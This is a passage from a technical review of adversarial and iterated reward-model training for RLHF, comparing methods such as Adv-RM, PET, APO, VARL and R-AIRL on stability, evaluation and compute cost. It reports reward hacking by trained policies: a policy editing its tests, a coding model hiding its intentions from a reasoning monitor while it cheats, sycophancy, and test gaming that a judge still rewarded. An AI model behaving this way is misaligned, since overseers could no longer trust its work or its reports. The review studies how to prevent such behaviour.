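In the second round, the policy trained with the continued reward model still had the highest average score of those compared, but in the third, training with the continued reward model failed to align the policy. The reward model's accuracy could not have been used to predict this failure, since its 64.23% in the third round was the highest of its three results. Its calibration error did rise before the failure, so that may be a better warning sign, although one failure can't establish this.

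Continuing to train the same reward model may have done harm because every round reused the same 20,000 human comparisons, and repeated training on them can make a reward model overconfident. Restarting the reward model discards that overconfidence, but Adv-RM also restarts and still stopped improving after two rounds.

### Forgetting earlier exploits

A restarted reward model trains only on the latest policy's samples, so its new training pairs don't penalize exploits that the policy has dropped. A reward model that keeps training from its earlier weights can also lose those penalties, but more gradually. Suppose a policy first exploits length, then switches to flattery once the reward model penalizes long answers. After enough updates on flattering answers of ordinary length, the reward model may score long answers highly again, and the policy can return to them.

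A replay buffer reduces this risk by keeping old samples in the training data. VARL uses two buffers. One holds the most recent samples that passed the verifier, and the other, a long-term buffer, holds a roughly uniform random selection of all such samples so far. Each discriminator batch has 512 demonstrations and 256 policy samples from each buffer. An exploit found in 5% of the long-term buffer would therefore appear in about 13 examples per batch, even if the current policy never used it.

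R-AIRL uses a shorter buffer, which keeps only the 50 most recent batches, while the adversarial phase lasts 400 steps. If each step adds one batch, the discriminator stops training on examples of an exploit about 50 steps after the policy stops using it.

Replay also changes the reward, because the discriminator now compares the demonstrations with a mix of current and old policy samples. Suppose that the demonstrators and the current policy both produce A and B equally often, but A makes up 90% of the old samples. If half the policy samples come from the long-term buffer, the ideal discriminator gives A 0.42 and B 0.63. This rewards the policy for shifting toward B, even though it already matches the demonstrations. The effect should fade as newer samples fill the buffer, but until then replay can itself cause some overshooting.

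### Separating samples by superficial features

Cycling can also occur in a single conspicuous feature, such as length. When VARL's discriminator read whole stories, the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. This is the closest counterpart to the xy game in these experiments. If the policy's stories are too long, the discriminator favours short ones, and the policy can make them too short before the discriminator adjusts. Having the discriminator read summaries instead steadied training and raised the verifier's reward.

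R-AIRL has a rule that a policy's solution counts as good if its final answer matches the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues tested this rule with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K. Adding it raised accuracy from 31% to 56%, and the probability that the learned reward ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 62% to 77%.

They then added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. This brought the ranking figure to as much as 85%, but the policy's accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without the rule to 0.54 with all the changes, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

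Fanconi and colleagues conclude that matching answers is the key to rewarding reasoning instead of style. Matching puts both styles among the good examples, but it also gives the discriminator information about which of the policy's answers agree with the expert. Some of the 25-point gain probably comes from that information. The inserted errors are a cleaner test of the style explanation, and they improved the ranking of solutions much more than they improved the policy.

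### Rising reward without better answers

A policy's learned reward can rise because its answers have improved or because the discriminator has become worse. Similarly, discriminator accuracy approaches 50% if the policy's answers become as good as the expert's, but also if the discriminator can no longer distinguish bad answers from the expert's.

Fanconi and colleagues tracked the learned reward, the discriminator's accuracy and the policy's accuracy on held-out questions. Their main example is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on MMLU-Pro. They treat a rise in reward or a fall in discriminator accuracy as progress only if held-out accuracy also improves. In some runs held-out accuracy did not improve, and this happened more often when the discriminator scored more of the tokens.

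The final results show the same pattern. These are the average accuracies of the three policies on each task:

| Tokens scored | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Every fifteenth token | 78.1% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| Every token | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |

The GSM8K average combines very different results for individual models. Scoring every token instead of only the last one lowered Qwen2.5's score by 47 points and Llama's by 16, but Qwen3's by less than one. On MedReason, the choice made little difference. The reported uncertainty comes from resampling test questions, so it does not measure how much results would vary between repeated training runs. Fanconi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so a collapse late in training is unlikely to explain the Qwen2.5 result.

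One proposed cause of the instability is mistakes in individual token scores, but random mistakes should partly cancel because R-AIRL averages the scores over each solution before updating the policy. A more likely cause is systematic error in the labels. When the discriminator scores every token, each token of a bad example is labeled bad, including the correct steps before the first mistake. Scoring only the last token avoids this problem because the discriminator has seen the whole solution by then.

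Large rewards seem to be a smaller problem. R-AIRL limits each token's reward to a fixed range, and Fanconi and colleagues varied that range with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. Accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% with no clear trend, and it was 58% with no limit. The runs kept the KL penalty, the replay buffer and the extra discriminator updates, so the limit might matter more without them.

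### How fast each model should learn

A new discriminator hasn't been trained on the task, so its first rewards would be close to random. VARL therefore trains only the discriminator for the first 20 steps, and R-AIRL for the first 250. Once the policy starts to change, a low learning rate keeps the discriminator's recent training data relevant. VARL uses 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both models. R-AIRL uses 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy and twice that for the discriminator.

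R-AIRL updates the discriminator three times for every policy update, because an undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards that the policy can exploit. VARL does nearly the opposite, skipping the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or higher, so that the discriminator doesn't become too strong for the policy.

Differences in the reward may explain why both choices make sense. VARL rewards a correct response with the discriminator's probability D. If two correct responses get D = 0.2 and D = 0.6, the difference of 0.4 gives the policy a clear direction. A much stronger discriminator might give them 0.001 and 0.003, a difference of only 0.002. VARL does not rescale rewards by their spread within a group, so its update would become very small. R-AIRL uses log-odds, which would still differ by 1.1 in the second case, and it does rescale, so a strong discriminator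 weakens its updates much less.

VARL's verifier filtering, which limits the discriminator's training to correct responses, is also meant to make training steadier.

Neither group appears to have tested warm-up or replay by leaving it out. The evidence for the main remedies is therefore uneven:

| Remedy | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data-fit term | APO | Tested, with a large effect |
| Bradley-Terry loss instead of a linear one | APO | Tested for one round, with an uncertain effect |
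| Restarting the reward model | APO | Tested over three rounds |
| Summaries as discriminator input | VARL | Tested on stories |
| Labels based on matching answers | R-AIRL | Tested, with a large effect |
| Scoring only the last token | R-AIRL | Tested, with effects that varied by model and task |
| Limiting the size of rewards | R-AIRL | Tested, with no clear effect |
| Warm-up and replay buffers | VARL, R-AIRL | Adopted |
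| Low learning rate, accuracy threshold and verifier filtering | VARL | Adopted |
| Three discriminator updates per policy update | R-AIRL | Adopted |

VARL's arithmetic experiment shows why the untested remedies are hard to judge. The policy began editing its tests around step 30, but the rate of editing soon fell back to nearly zero. Replay may have stopped the exploit from returning, or edited tests may simply have been easy for the discriminator to recognize. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

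### Errors that both models share

Training can also stabilize with an error still in place. Suppose that 10% of the reference responses and 10% of the policy's samples contain an invented citation. The discriminator can't use these citations to separate the two groups, so it doesn't learn to score them lower, and the policy doesn't learn to remove them. The same happens if the discriminator can't detect that a citation is invented. Penalties, slower learning and replay make the models settle, but they don't fix the error because they don't change which differences the discriminator can use.

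In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call this kind of mutual adjustment evaluator–policy co-adaptation. They use the term for any cycle in which developers improve an evaluator and then train a policy against the improved version. In their clearest example, a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning to detect cheating. The monitor worked well at first, but when its verdicts became part of the training reward, the model learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions while it continued to cheat.

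That experiment had no reward model training against the policy's samples, so it is only indirect evidence about min-max games. A discriminator that kept training might have learned to recognize the disguised reasoning, but only if that reasoning still differed from the references in a way it could detect.

New human labels can expose a shared error if the labellers notice it. Wang and colleagues cite work on repeated RLHF in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimization, though the gains shrank with each round.

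## Effects on the trained policy, by gold reward, judges and human ratings

A game can improve the trained policy by raising the peak quality it reaches during training or by reducing the decline after that peak. Suppose gold reward peaks at 1.00 and falls to 0.40 by the end of the run under an ordinary reward model, but peaks at 1.05 and ends at 1.00 under an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model then gains only 0.05 for a developer who can recognize the peak and stop there, but 0.60 for one who trains to the end.

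The experiments also differ in how they measure quality. In a gold-reward experiment, the gold reward model's scores are correct by definition. Other reward models, language-model judges and people can only estimate quality. These are the main results, with the baseline's figure first where there are two:

| Method | Who or what scored the policy | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Gold reward model | Ordinary reward model | Slightly higher peak, smaller decline |
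| Adv-RM | Two judges and a reward model | Ordinary reward model | Better than the initial model for 2 to 3 times as many steps |
| PET, best of 64 | Judge, against human summaries | Ordinary reward model | 32.0%, 39.2% |
| PET, then PPO without a KL penalty | Judge, against human summaries | PPO with a KL penalty | 40.5%, 41.4% (average of two runs) |
| PET, then PPO without a KL penalty | Ground truth for film reviews | DPO | 95.0, 96.1 (average of two runs) |
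| APO with DPO | Related reward model | DPO with an ordinary reward model | 2.445, 2.633 |
| RPO | Judge | DPO | Preferred in 56% and 54% of comparisons |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Judge, against the SFT model | PPO with a KL penalty | 62.8%, 71.8% |
| AdvPO | People, with assistance | PPO and uncertainty penalties | Preferred |

### Gold reward and ground truth

Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM in the standard gold-reward experiment, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and policies with eight billion. With an ordinary reward model, gold reward peaked after 50 steps. With Adv-RM, it peaked slightly higher and declined little afterwards, and the responses showed little of the usual growth in length. Over three random seeds, Adv-RM did at least as well as every baseline, including two kinds of ensemble. Bukharin and colleagues call the gain in the best score small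 and describe the benefit as mostly resistance to reward hacking.

One would expect Adv-RM to bring only a small gain at the peak, because it hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses. Early in training, the policy's responses still resemble the ones labellers compared, so Adv-RM's extra training pairs matter only once the policy starts producing stranger text.

Gao and colleagues' curves would suggest a larger gain, though. In their formula for best-of-n sampling, the peak is a²/4b, so halving b, the constant that governs the decline, would double the peak. The gain may have been smaller because the policy trained with Adv-RM stayed closer to the initial model, since it had less reward to gain from strange responses. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence instead of training steps would help test this.

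The gold reward model has known faults too. Adv-RM's attacker later fooled the same 70-billion-parameter model with long answers containing gibberish. No policy trained on its scores, so a policy was unlikely to find that fault. But the smaller reward models learned from its labels and belong to the same Llama 3.1 family, so they may share some of its errors, and the experiment can't reveal those.

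Xu and colleagues used a task with a simpler ground truth, in which the policy continues an IMDB film review and should make it positive. The same language model labels the training comparisons and scores the finished reviews by how likely they are to be positive. In the first run, PPO with PET's reward model and no KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary PPO with the penalty.

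PET beat DPO in the first run but not in the second, which used another random seed. PET's average over the two runs was 96.1 ± 2.2, so it scored about 93.9 in the second. DPO scored 95.0 both times. PET beat ordinary PPO in both runs, by 6.5 points and then by about 1.7.

The score also measures only sentiment. A review that praised the film in repetitive or incoherent sentences could still score close to 100, and PPO without a penalty does nothing directly to keep the text fluent. The SFT model already scored 89.6, which leaves little room for any method to score higher.

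Liu and colleagues tested RPO on questions with known answers, so scoring needed no judge. They report that a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 49.9% of school mathematics problems after RPO and 45.3% after DPO. RPO also scored higher on easy science questions (79.1% to 75.7%), but the two were level on harder science questions and on basic Python problems. For these tests, they used a variant of RPO that averages the imitation loss over the tokens of each response and gives it a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.005. The model had scored 45.4% on mathematics before training, about the same as after DPO, so RPO's gain may simply come from imitating good answers more strongly, which makes it weak evidence about overoptimization.

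### APO's scores from a related reward model

Cheng and colleagues scored APO's policies mainly with two reward models that they trained for the purpose. These are the average scores from the broader of the two after one round of training. Alpaca2 is the LLaMA-2 model that the team fine-tuned on Alpaca's data:

| Policy training | Alpaca, ordinary reward model | Alpaca, APO | Alpaca2, ordinary reward model | Alpaca2, APO |
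|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 1.546 | 1.610 | 1.582 | 1.623 |
| RRHF | 1.719 | 1.988 | 2.201 | 2.302 |
| DPO | 2.345 | 2.614 | 2.445 | 2.633 |

APO improved all six scores, as it did under the second scoring model, but the gains were modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, APO's gain of 0.188 with DPO on Alpaca2 corresponds to winning 54.7% of comparisons, and its gain with best-of-n fine-tuning on the same model corresponds to 51.0%. Replacing best-of-n fine-tuning with DPO raised the score by 0.863 without APO, so the choice of policy training method mattered much more than APO.

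These scores come from models trained to predict human labels, which they do with about 72% to 73% accuracy on the HH test pairs, so they are not gold rewards. One scoring model was trained on all 86,000 HH comparisons, and the other on the same comparisons plus two further datasets. Both training sets include the 20,000 comparisons used to train the reward models under test, and all of these models started from LLaMA-7B. The scoring models can therefore share errors with the reward models. If the HH labels favour long replies, for example, a policy can learn to write longer replies and the scoring models will give them higher scores. Memorized answers are not the problem, because the policies answered separate test prompts.

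The two scoring models sometimes give different results. For DPO on Alpaca, APO's gain was 0.269 under the broader model and only 0.074 under the other. The broader model's extra data included preferences from a dataset built around GPT-4, which also wrote APO's golden responses, so it may give higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4's. The broader model also scores LLaMA2-Chat, Meta's own chat model, above Alpaca2 trained with APO and DPO (2.801 to 2.633), while the other scores it below (1.961 to 2.085).

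APO's lead over the ordinary reward model grew over the three rounds of best-of-n fine-tuning. This is the APO result most relevant to a min-max game, but it comes from one policy method and the same scoring models.

### Language-model judges

For summaries of Reddit posts, Xu and colleagues had a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters choose between each policy's summary and a human one. The SFT model, with one billion parameters, won 25.6% of the time. Best-of-n sampling from that model gave these win rates:

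| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The paper's caption labels these numbers as IMDB results, which must be a mistake, because the surrounding text describes summarization and the 32.0% reappears in the paper's summarization results.

PET had a higher win rate than the ordinary reward model at every n, but there was no decline for it to prevent, since the ordinary model's win rate was still rising at n = 128. PET's lead shrank from 9.8 points at n = 16 to 2.6 at n = 128, and its own win rate varied by two or three points without a trend. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since PET makes another pass through the human comparisons after the ordinary reward model is finished. A control that made the same extra pass without the relative score would separate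 the two effects.

The PPO results do concern a decline. Each cell gives the win rate against human summaries, followed by the KL divergence from the reference policy:

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2%, KL 9.2 | 7.2%, KL 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0%, KL 11.6 | 40.8%, KL 114.0 |

Without a penalty, PPO with the ordinary reward model produced a policy far worse than the SFT model it started from. PET prevented this. However, developers normally use a penalty, and PET scored only 0.6 points higher than that usual setup, or 0.9 points averaged over two runs. The practical benefit is that PET makes the penalty unnecessary in this setting. These results cover only final policies, so they don't show whether the policy that ended up worse than the SFT model had been good earlier in training.

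PET does better when the policies are compared directly. Over two runs, the judge preferred PET's summaries to ordinary PPO's 57.2% of the time and to DPO's 51.2% of the time, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Ordinary PPO lost to PET by more than DPO did, even though it had a higher win rate against human summaries (40.5%, compared with 37.5% for DPO). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a higher win rate against human summaries does not necessarily beat another policy head to head.

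The evidence that RPO outperforms DPO is less certain. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral model and a Gemma model, each with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare responses to 200 held-out prompts for each. They kept 150 comparisons per model after removing unusable verdicts. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. The standard error of each figure is about four percentage points, and even the combined 55% is less than two standard errors above an even split.

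RPO also scored higher than DPO on two public benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, RPO scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 with Mistral and 7.92 to 7.69 with Gemma. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model, with a correction for length. RPO's win rate was 23.3% to DPO's 21.2% with Mistral and 15.5% to 15.4% with Gemma. All four differences favour RPO, which is stronger evidence than one small difference would be, but some are too small to matter.

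None of these RPO comparisons measures how quality changes during training. Liu and colleagues present the falling log-probability of preferred responses under DPO as a sign of overoptimization, and RPO reduced that fall. But the log-probabilities do not show that DPO's quality declined or that RPO prevented a decline, because a policy can become less likely to produce one good response while becoming more likely to produce others that are just as good.

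In a second Adv-RM experiment, with reward models trained on human comparisons, Bukharin and colleagues tracked judged quality during training. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored the policies on 128 held-out prompts. The policy trained with ordinary RLHF peaked after about 80 steps. The Adv-RM policy stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary RLHF policy did.

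A policy can remain better than the initial model long after its peak, so the result shows how much longer a developer can train before the policy becomes worse than the initial model, not how much better the best policy is. The closest baseline was RRM, which adds training pairs whose rejected response belongs to a different prompt. RRM needs no attacker, and Bukharin and colleagues found it quite strong, though less stable than Adv-RM. They note that the two methods could be combined.

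A language-model judge also preferred the policies trained with Tamber and colleagues' combined method, but that preference does not show whether the policies reached a higher peak or declined less.

### A judge can prefer a policy that cheats

Beigi and colleagues measured specific kinds of reward hacking alongside a judge's overall preference, so their results can be used to check the judge. They compared Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) with other methods on three tasks and three base models. These are results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The sycophancy rate measures how often a policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the gaming rate is the share of programs that exploit the visible tests, according to GPT-4. The win rates are GPT-4o's preferences over the SFT model:

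| Training | Sycophancy rate | Win rate, sycophancy task | Gaming rate | Held-out tests passed | Win rate, coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1% | – | 3.8% | 31.6% | – |
| PPO | 67.6% | 62.3% | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 62.8% | 43.7% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 64.1% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 66.2% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 59.2% |
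| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 64.8% | 32.3% | 36.8% | 58.4% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 71.8% | 18.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |

PPO nearly doubled the sycophancy rate and raised the gaming rate from 3.8% to 56.9%, yet GPT-4o preferred the PPO policy's responses to the SFT model's on both tasks. The PPO policy did pass more held-out tests, and GPT-4o may have weighed that improvement correctly. But a win rate combines ability and cheating in a single number, so a study that reported only win rates would have recorded an improvement without showing the increase in cheating.

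ARA reduced cheating much more than it improved ability. Compared with PPO, it lowered the gaming rate by 38.5 points and raised the share of held-out tests passed by 1.3 points. On the sycophancy task, its helpfulness score was slightly lower than PPO's (78.6 vs. 79.2). Results were similar for the other two base models, except that ARA was slightly more helpful than PPO with Qwen. In the length experiment, ARA's responses with Llama 3.1 averaged 157 tokens, compared with 341 for PPO and 142 for the SFT model.

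The table also includes a test of Adv-RM by a different team. Adv-RM led to less sycophancy and gaming than PPO with a penalty or an ensemble, and it passed about as many held-out tests as PPO. This supports Bukharin and colleagues' finding that Adv-RM mainly protects against exploitation. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining exploits to errors shared by both of Adv-RM's reward models, but these results do not isolate that cause.

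One possible reason GPT-4o prefers a policy that games tests is that a program that returns the expected outputs can look correct to a judge that doesn't run it on new inputs. Llama 405B, one of the judges that scored Adv-RM's policies, may also have missed some of their faults, since it confirmed far fewer of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model than people did.

### Human ratings

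Few of these experiments had people rate the trained policies. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 test prompts and had annotators choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, one from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and one from its APO counterpart. The annotators favoured APO, and GPT-4's choices on the full test set did too. When GPT-4 compared each policy with the original Alpaca2, adding APO to DPO raised the win rate from 68.9% to 74.2% and left the loss rate at 14.9%. For best-of-n fine-tuning, APO barely changed either rate.

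GPT-4 is a less independent judge than the human annotators, because it also wrote the golden responses that APO's reward model was trained to prefer. The human test avoids that problem but used only 100 prompts. At that size, the standard error of a win rate is about five percentage points, so a true preference of 55% could easily look like a tie. Detecting such a preference 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, would take about 780 comparisons.

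Zhang and colleagues evaluated AdvPO on HH conversations and Reddit summaries, using what they call human-assisted evaluation. They report better results than standard PPO and than methods that penalize each response's uncertainty separately. The second comparison is more informative because it tests their theoretical claim that a penalty on the average is less conservative than separate penalties. Having results on both tasks also makes it less likely that AdvPO's gain depends on one dataset.

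In the Adv-RM experiments, people rated the attacker's responses but not the final policies. Their ratings confirm that the attacker finds bad responses, but the evidence that retraining improves the policy comes from reward models and language-model judges. For PET and RPO, all the evidence about policies comes from automatic evaluation.

Results on Reddit summaries show why the type of rater matters. Policies with about one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 61% of the time when judged by Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, 73.6% by Ackermann and colleagues' gold reward model, and about 41% by Xu and colleagues' Qwen judge. The policies and training also differ, so these figures do not isolate the rater's effect, but with different raters, the win rates cannot be used to rank the three methods.

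### Data, tuning and computation

Liu and colleagues gave RPO and DPO the same comparisons, starting models and shared settings, and RPO needs no extra model. They tuned only RPO's additional weight, using prompts separate from the final test, and left DPO at recommended settings. That small advantage could matter, because RPO's lead was about two points and DPO's results can vary by eight between training runs with different settings. Another team's earlier DPO model, trained from Mistral on the same preference dataset, had a length-corrected win rate of 13.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 21.2% for Liu and colleagues' own DPO model.

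RPO did worse when Xu and colleagues ran it. Its win rate against human summaries averaged 33.6% over two runs, compared with 37.5% for DPO, and it scored 93.1 on IMDB, compared with DPO's 95.0. The team used the original code and removed a chat template that had hurt RPO, but they kept the original settings, which Liu and colleagues had chosen for chat models seven times larger. Either RPO needs new tuning for each task, or its advantage over DPO is too small to carry over to other tasks.

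The comparison between PET and other methods was mostly fair, since every method used the same SFT model and, where needed, the same ordinary reward model. The main weakness is that ordinary PPO was tested with only one penalty weight, and a better weight could easily add the 0.9 points that separated the two methods. Xu and colleagues also left out a competing method, inference-time pessimism, after it did poorly with 64 samples per prompt. Its inventors had used 8,192, so leaving it out was fairer than reporting a weak version, but PET was therefore not compared with any pessimistic best-of-n method.

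Bukharin and colleagues tuned their baselines about as carefully as Adv-RM, trying three penalty weights for the ensemble, three amounts of extra data for RRM, and three weights for Adv-RM's attacker. But Adv-RM needs about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. A developer could instead put that computation into a larger reward model, which also delayed the peak in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Without a comparison to a larger reward model, the results show that Adv-RM works but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

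The Auditor in ARA was trained with information that most baselines, such as an ordinary reward model or an ensemble, lacked. Beigi and colleagues checked its genuine examples against a measure of true performance on each task, and trained a separate attack for each kind of hacking that they later measured. The fairest comparison is with the reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. With Llama 3.1, ARA beat it by 6.7 points on sycophancy and 13.9 on gaming.

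APO had the largest data advantage, because only its reward model learned from GPT-4's answers (the "golden responses"). To address this, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the policies directly on the golden responses, which gave scores of 2.179 for Alpaca and 2.310 for Alpaca2. They conclude that golden responses are more useful in APO than in direct fine-tuning, because RRHF and DPO scored higher.

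The scores only partly support that conclusion. Direct fine-tuning beat APO with best-of-n fine-tuning by more than half a point on both models. It also beat APO with RRHF on Alpaca, 2.179 to 1.988, and nearly tied with it on Alpaca2. DPO scored higher than direct fine-tuning even with the ordinary reward model, at 2.345 and 2.445, so the golden responses cannot explain that lead. A fairer test would first fine-tune the policy on the golden responses and then apply DPO with the ordinary reward model. Both sides would then have the same GPT-4 answers, so any remaining difference would come from how they used them.

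## Computing and labelling costs

Training a reward model against the policy saves human labels but takes more computation, because it requires extra responses, extra training runs or both. Few papers report running times, so for most methods one can only count operations from the training settings.

### Adv-RM's GPU hours

Bukharin and colleagues report times for models with eight billion parameters on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Training a reward model takes about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, or 32 GPU hours. Training a policy takes about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or 192 GPU hours, and training an attacker takes the same. Ordinary RLHF needs one reward model and one policy, which makes 224 GPU hours. For Adv-RM with two rounds they give 672, without listing the runs. The total matches this calculation:

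| Run | Number | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward model | 1 | 32 |
| Attacker | 2 | 384 |
| Retrained reward model | 2 | 64 |
| Final policy | 1 | 192 |
| Total | 6 | 672 |

This total excludes training r₂, the second reward model that the attacker needs. The omission is small. In the synthetic experiment, r₂ was another eight-billion-parameter model, so training it would add 32 GPU hours and bring the total to 704, or 736 if r₂ were also retrained between the rounds. A developer who already has a suitable second reward model can skip this training, as Bukharin and colleagues did when they attacked the three large reward models, although running a 70-billion-parameter model on every attacker response also takes computation.

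Finding out when to stop takes additional GPU time. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked, which a developer can learn only by training a third attacker. With that run and r₂ included, the total is 896 GPU hours, four times as many as ordinary RLHF takes. Tuning by trying three attacker weights in the first round alone would take another 384 GPU hours, though tuning an ensemble's penalty also takes several policy runs.

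The two attackers account for 86% of the 448 extra hours, so reducing their compute would save the most. This may be feasible, because an attacker with eight billion parameters was enough to fool a reward model with 340 billion, and only about 1,000 of an attacker's responses go into the new training data.

### Generating responses for PET and APO

PET has no attacker to train, but it generates a lot of text. Each prompt requires 64 summaries at the usual setting of n = 64, plus one reference summary. The reward model scores all 65, along with the two recorded responses in the comparison. Ordinary reward-model training scores only the two recorded responses and generates nothing. With 65,000 comparisons, about as many as Stiennon and colleagues released, one pass of PET would require about 4.2 million summaries. Most of these only have to be scored, because the gradient depends on only four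 responses per prompt.

Xu and colleagues used two A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, but don't report the running time. They chose n = 64 because of limited computing resources and suggest that PET could use larger values. Their results give little reason to do so, because the win rate of best-of-n sampling was only one point lower with n = 16 (38.2%) than with n = 64 (39.2%). With n = 16, PET needs 17 summaries per prompt instead of 65, so a developer could probably avoid about three quarters of the generation with little loss of quality.

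Best-of-n sampling also requires extra computation after training. A system that uses best-of-64 generates 64 responses for every answer it gives, so after about 66,000 answers it has generated as much text as the PET run in the example. PPO takes more training but generates only one response per answer afterwards, so it uses less computation overall in a system with many users.

Most of the extra work in APO is training the reward model. Each round generates 264,000 responses for policy training, as best-of-n fine-tuning with a fixed reward model would, plus 80,000 to pair with the golden responses. The game increases generation by only 30%, but its reward model trains on about 100,000 pairs in every round, while the baseline's trains once on 20,000. Over three rounds, that is about 15 times as many pairs.

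In APO's best-of-n version, training the policy takes less compute than training the reward model. Both models have seven billion parameters, but the policy learns from 66,000 chosen responses per round, while the reward model processes about 200,000. In Adv-RM, a policy run takes six times as many GPU hours as a reward-model run. The difference arises mainly because Adv-RM trains its policies with online reinforcement learning, which Cheng and colleagues avoided in APO.

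Restarting APO's reward model from LLaMA-7B each round kept its calibration error low. This takes no more computation than continuing from the previous round's weights, because the reward model makes one pass through the round's data either way.

### Discriminators that train alongside the policy

In VARL, the discriminator is a separate model initialized from the same weights as the policy, so the bug-fixing experiment trained two seven-billion-parameter models at once. Ordinary RLHF also needs a reward model for scoring, but a frozen one takes much less memory. By a common estimate, training with the Adam optimizer takes 16 bytes per parameter and scoring takes 2, so a discriminator of this size would need about 112 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a frozen reward model. RARO avoids the second model by using one network for both roles.

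Computation increases less than memory, because a frozen reward model would also have to score every sample. The extra computation comes from training the discriminator, which VARL does on 1,024 examples per update. A training pass is usually estimated to take about three times as much computation as a scoring pass, so each update takes as much as scoring about 3,000 responses. VARL skips some updates when the discriminator is already accurate, while R-AIRL makes three discriminator updates for every policy update.

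Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment also depended on an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each sampled story with a human one and wrote the summaries given to the discriminator. The human stories need to be summarized only once, but new policy samples that win the comparison need summaries throughout training. Losing samples don't need summaries because they get no reward, whatever the discriminator's output.

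VARL's demonstrations were cheap because they already existed or came from a model. The bug fixes came from programming-contest submissions, and the 25,000 stories came from Reddit users' replies to writing prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the demonstrations for the arithmetic task. Hiring people to write 25,000 stories would cost much more. Damani and colleagues list the need for a moderate number of demonstrations as one of VARL's limitations.

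### Which costs recur

Developers often train many policies on the same reward model, for example to compare learning rates or KL penalties. Adv-RM's extra 448 GPU hours are then needed only once, and each additional policy takes the usual 192. Five policies would take 1,440 GPU hours with Adv-RM, 45% more than the 992 with an ordinary reward model. For twenty policies, Adv-RM would take 12% more.

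This saving is available only when the reward model doesn't have to change with the policy:

| Method | Costs that several policies can share | Costs that recur with each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Attackers and retrained reward models | Policy training |
| PET | Pessimistic training of the reward model | Policy training, or n responses per answer |
| APO | Golden responses and human comparisons | Policy samples, reward-model training and policy training in every round |
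| VARL | Demonstrations and the verifier | Discriminator training and policy training |

Reusing a reward model from Adv-RM or PET is safest for policies that start from the same model as the policies used to train it. Bukharin and colleagues started both the attackers and the final policies from Llama 3.1 8B, so their results don't show whether the protection extends to a policy that starts from a different model. If a new policy found a new exploit, another round of Adv-RM would take 224 GPU hours, and the policy would then need retraining.

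Different policies may be able to share a reward model in APO, although its design implies that each needs its own. Cheng and colleagues trained one first-round reward model on samples from Alpaca and another on samples from Alpaca2, and their test accuracies were nearly the same (66.73% and 67.05%). Using one for both policies would have saved generating 80,000 responses and making a pass over 100,000 pairs. However, the test pairs came from neither policy, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that the reward models would rank each policy's responses equally well.

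VARL's discriminator is the least reusable, because it learns how the demonstrations differ from one policy's recent samples. A new policy may differ from the demonstrations in other ways.

### Collecting new labels between rounds

The main alternative is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, a gold reward model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy then trained with PPO for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty, which did little to prevent overoptimization. Most results cover eight random seeds.

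In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each policy restarted from the SFT model, gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round even at high KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues plot the improvement as curves and give no single percentage. The gains diminished after three rounds for most versions of the method, and some overoptimization remained after four. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but their distributions still drifted apart at high KL divergence in every round.

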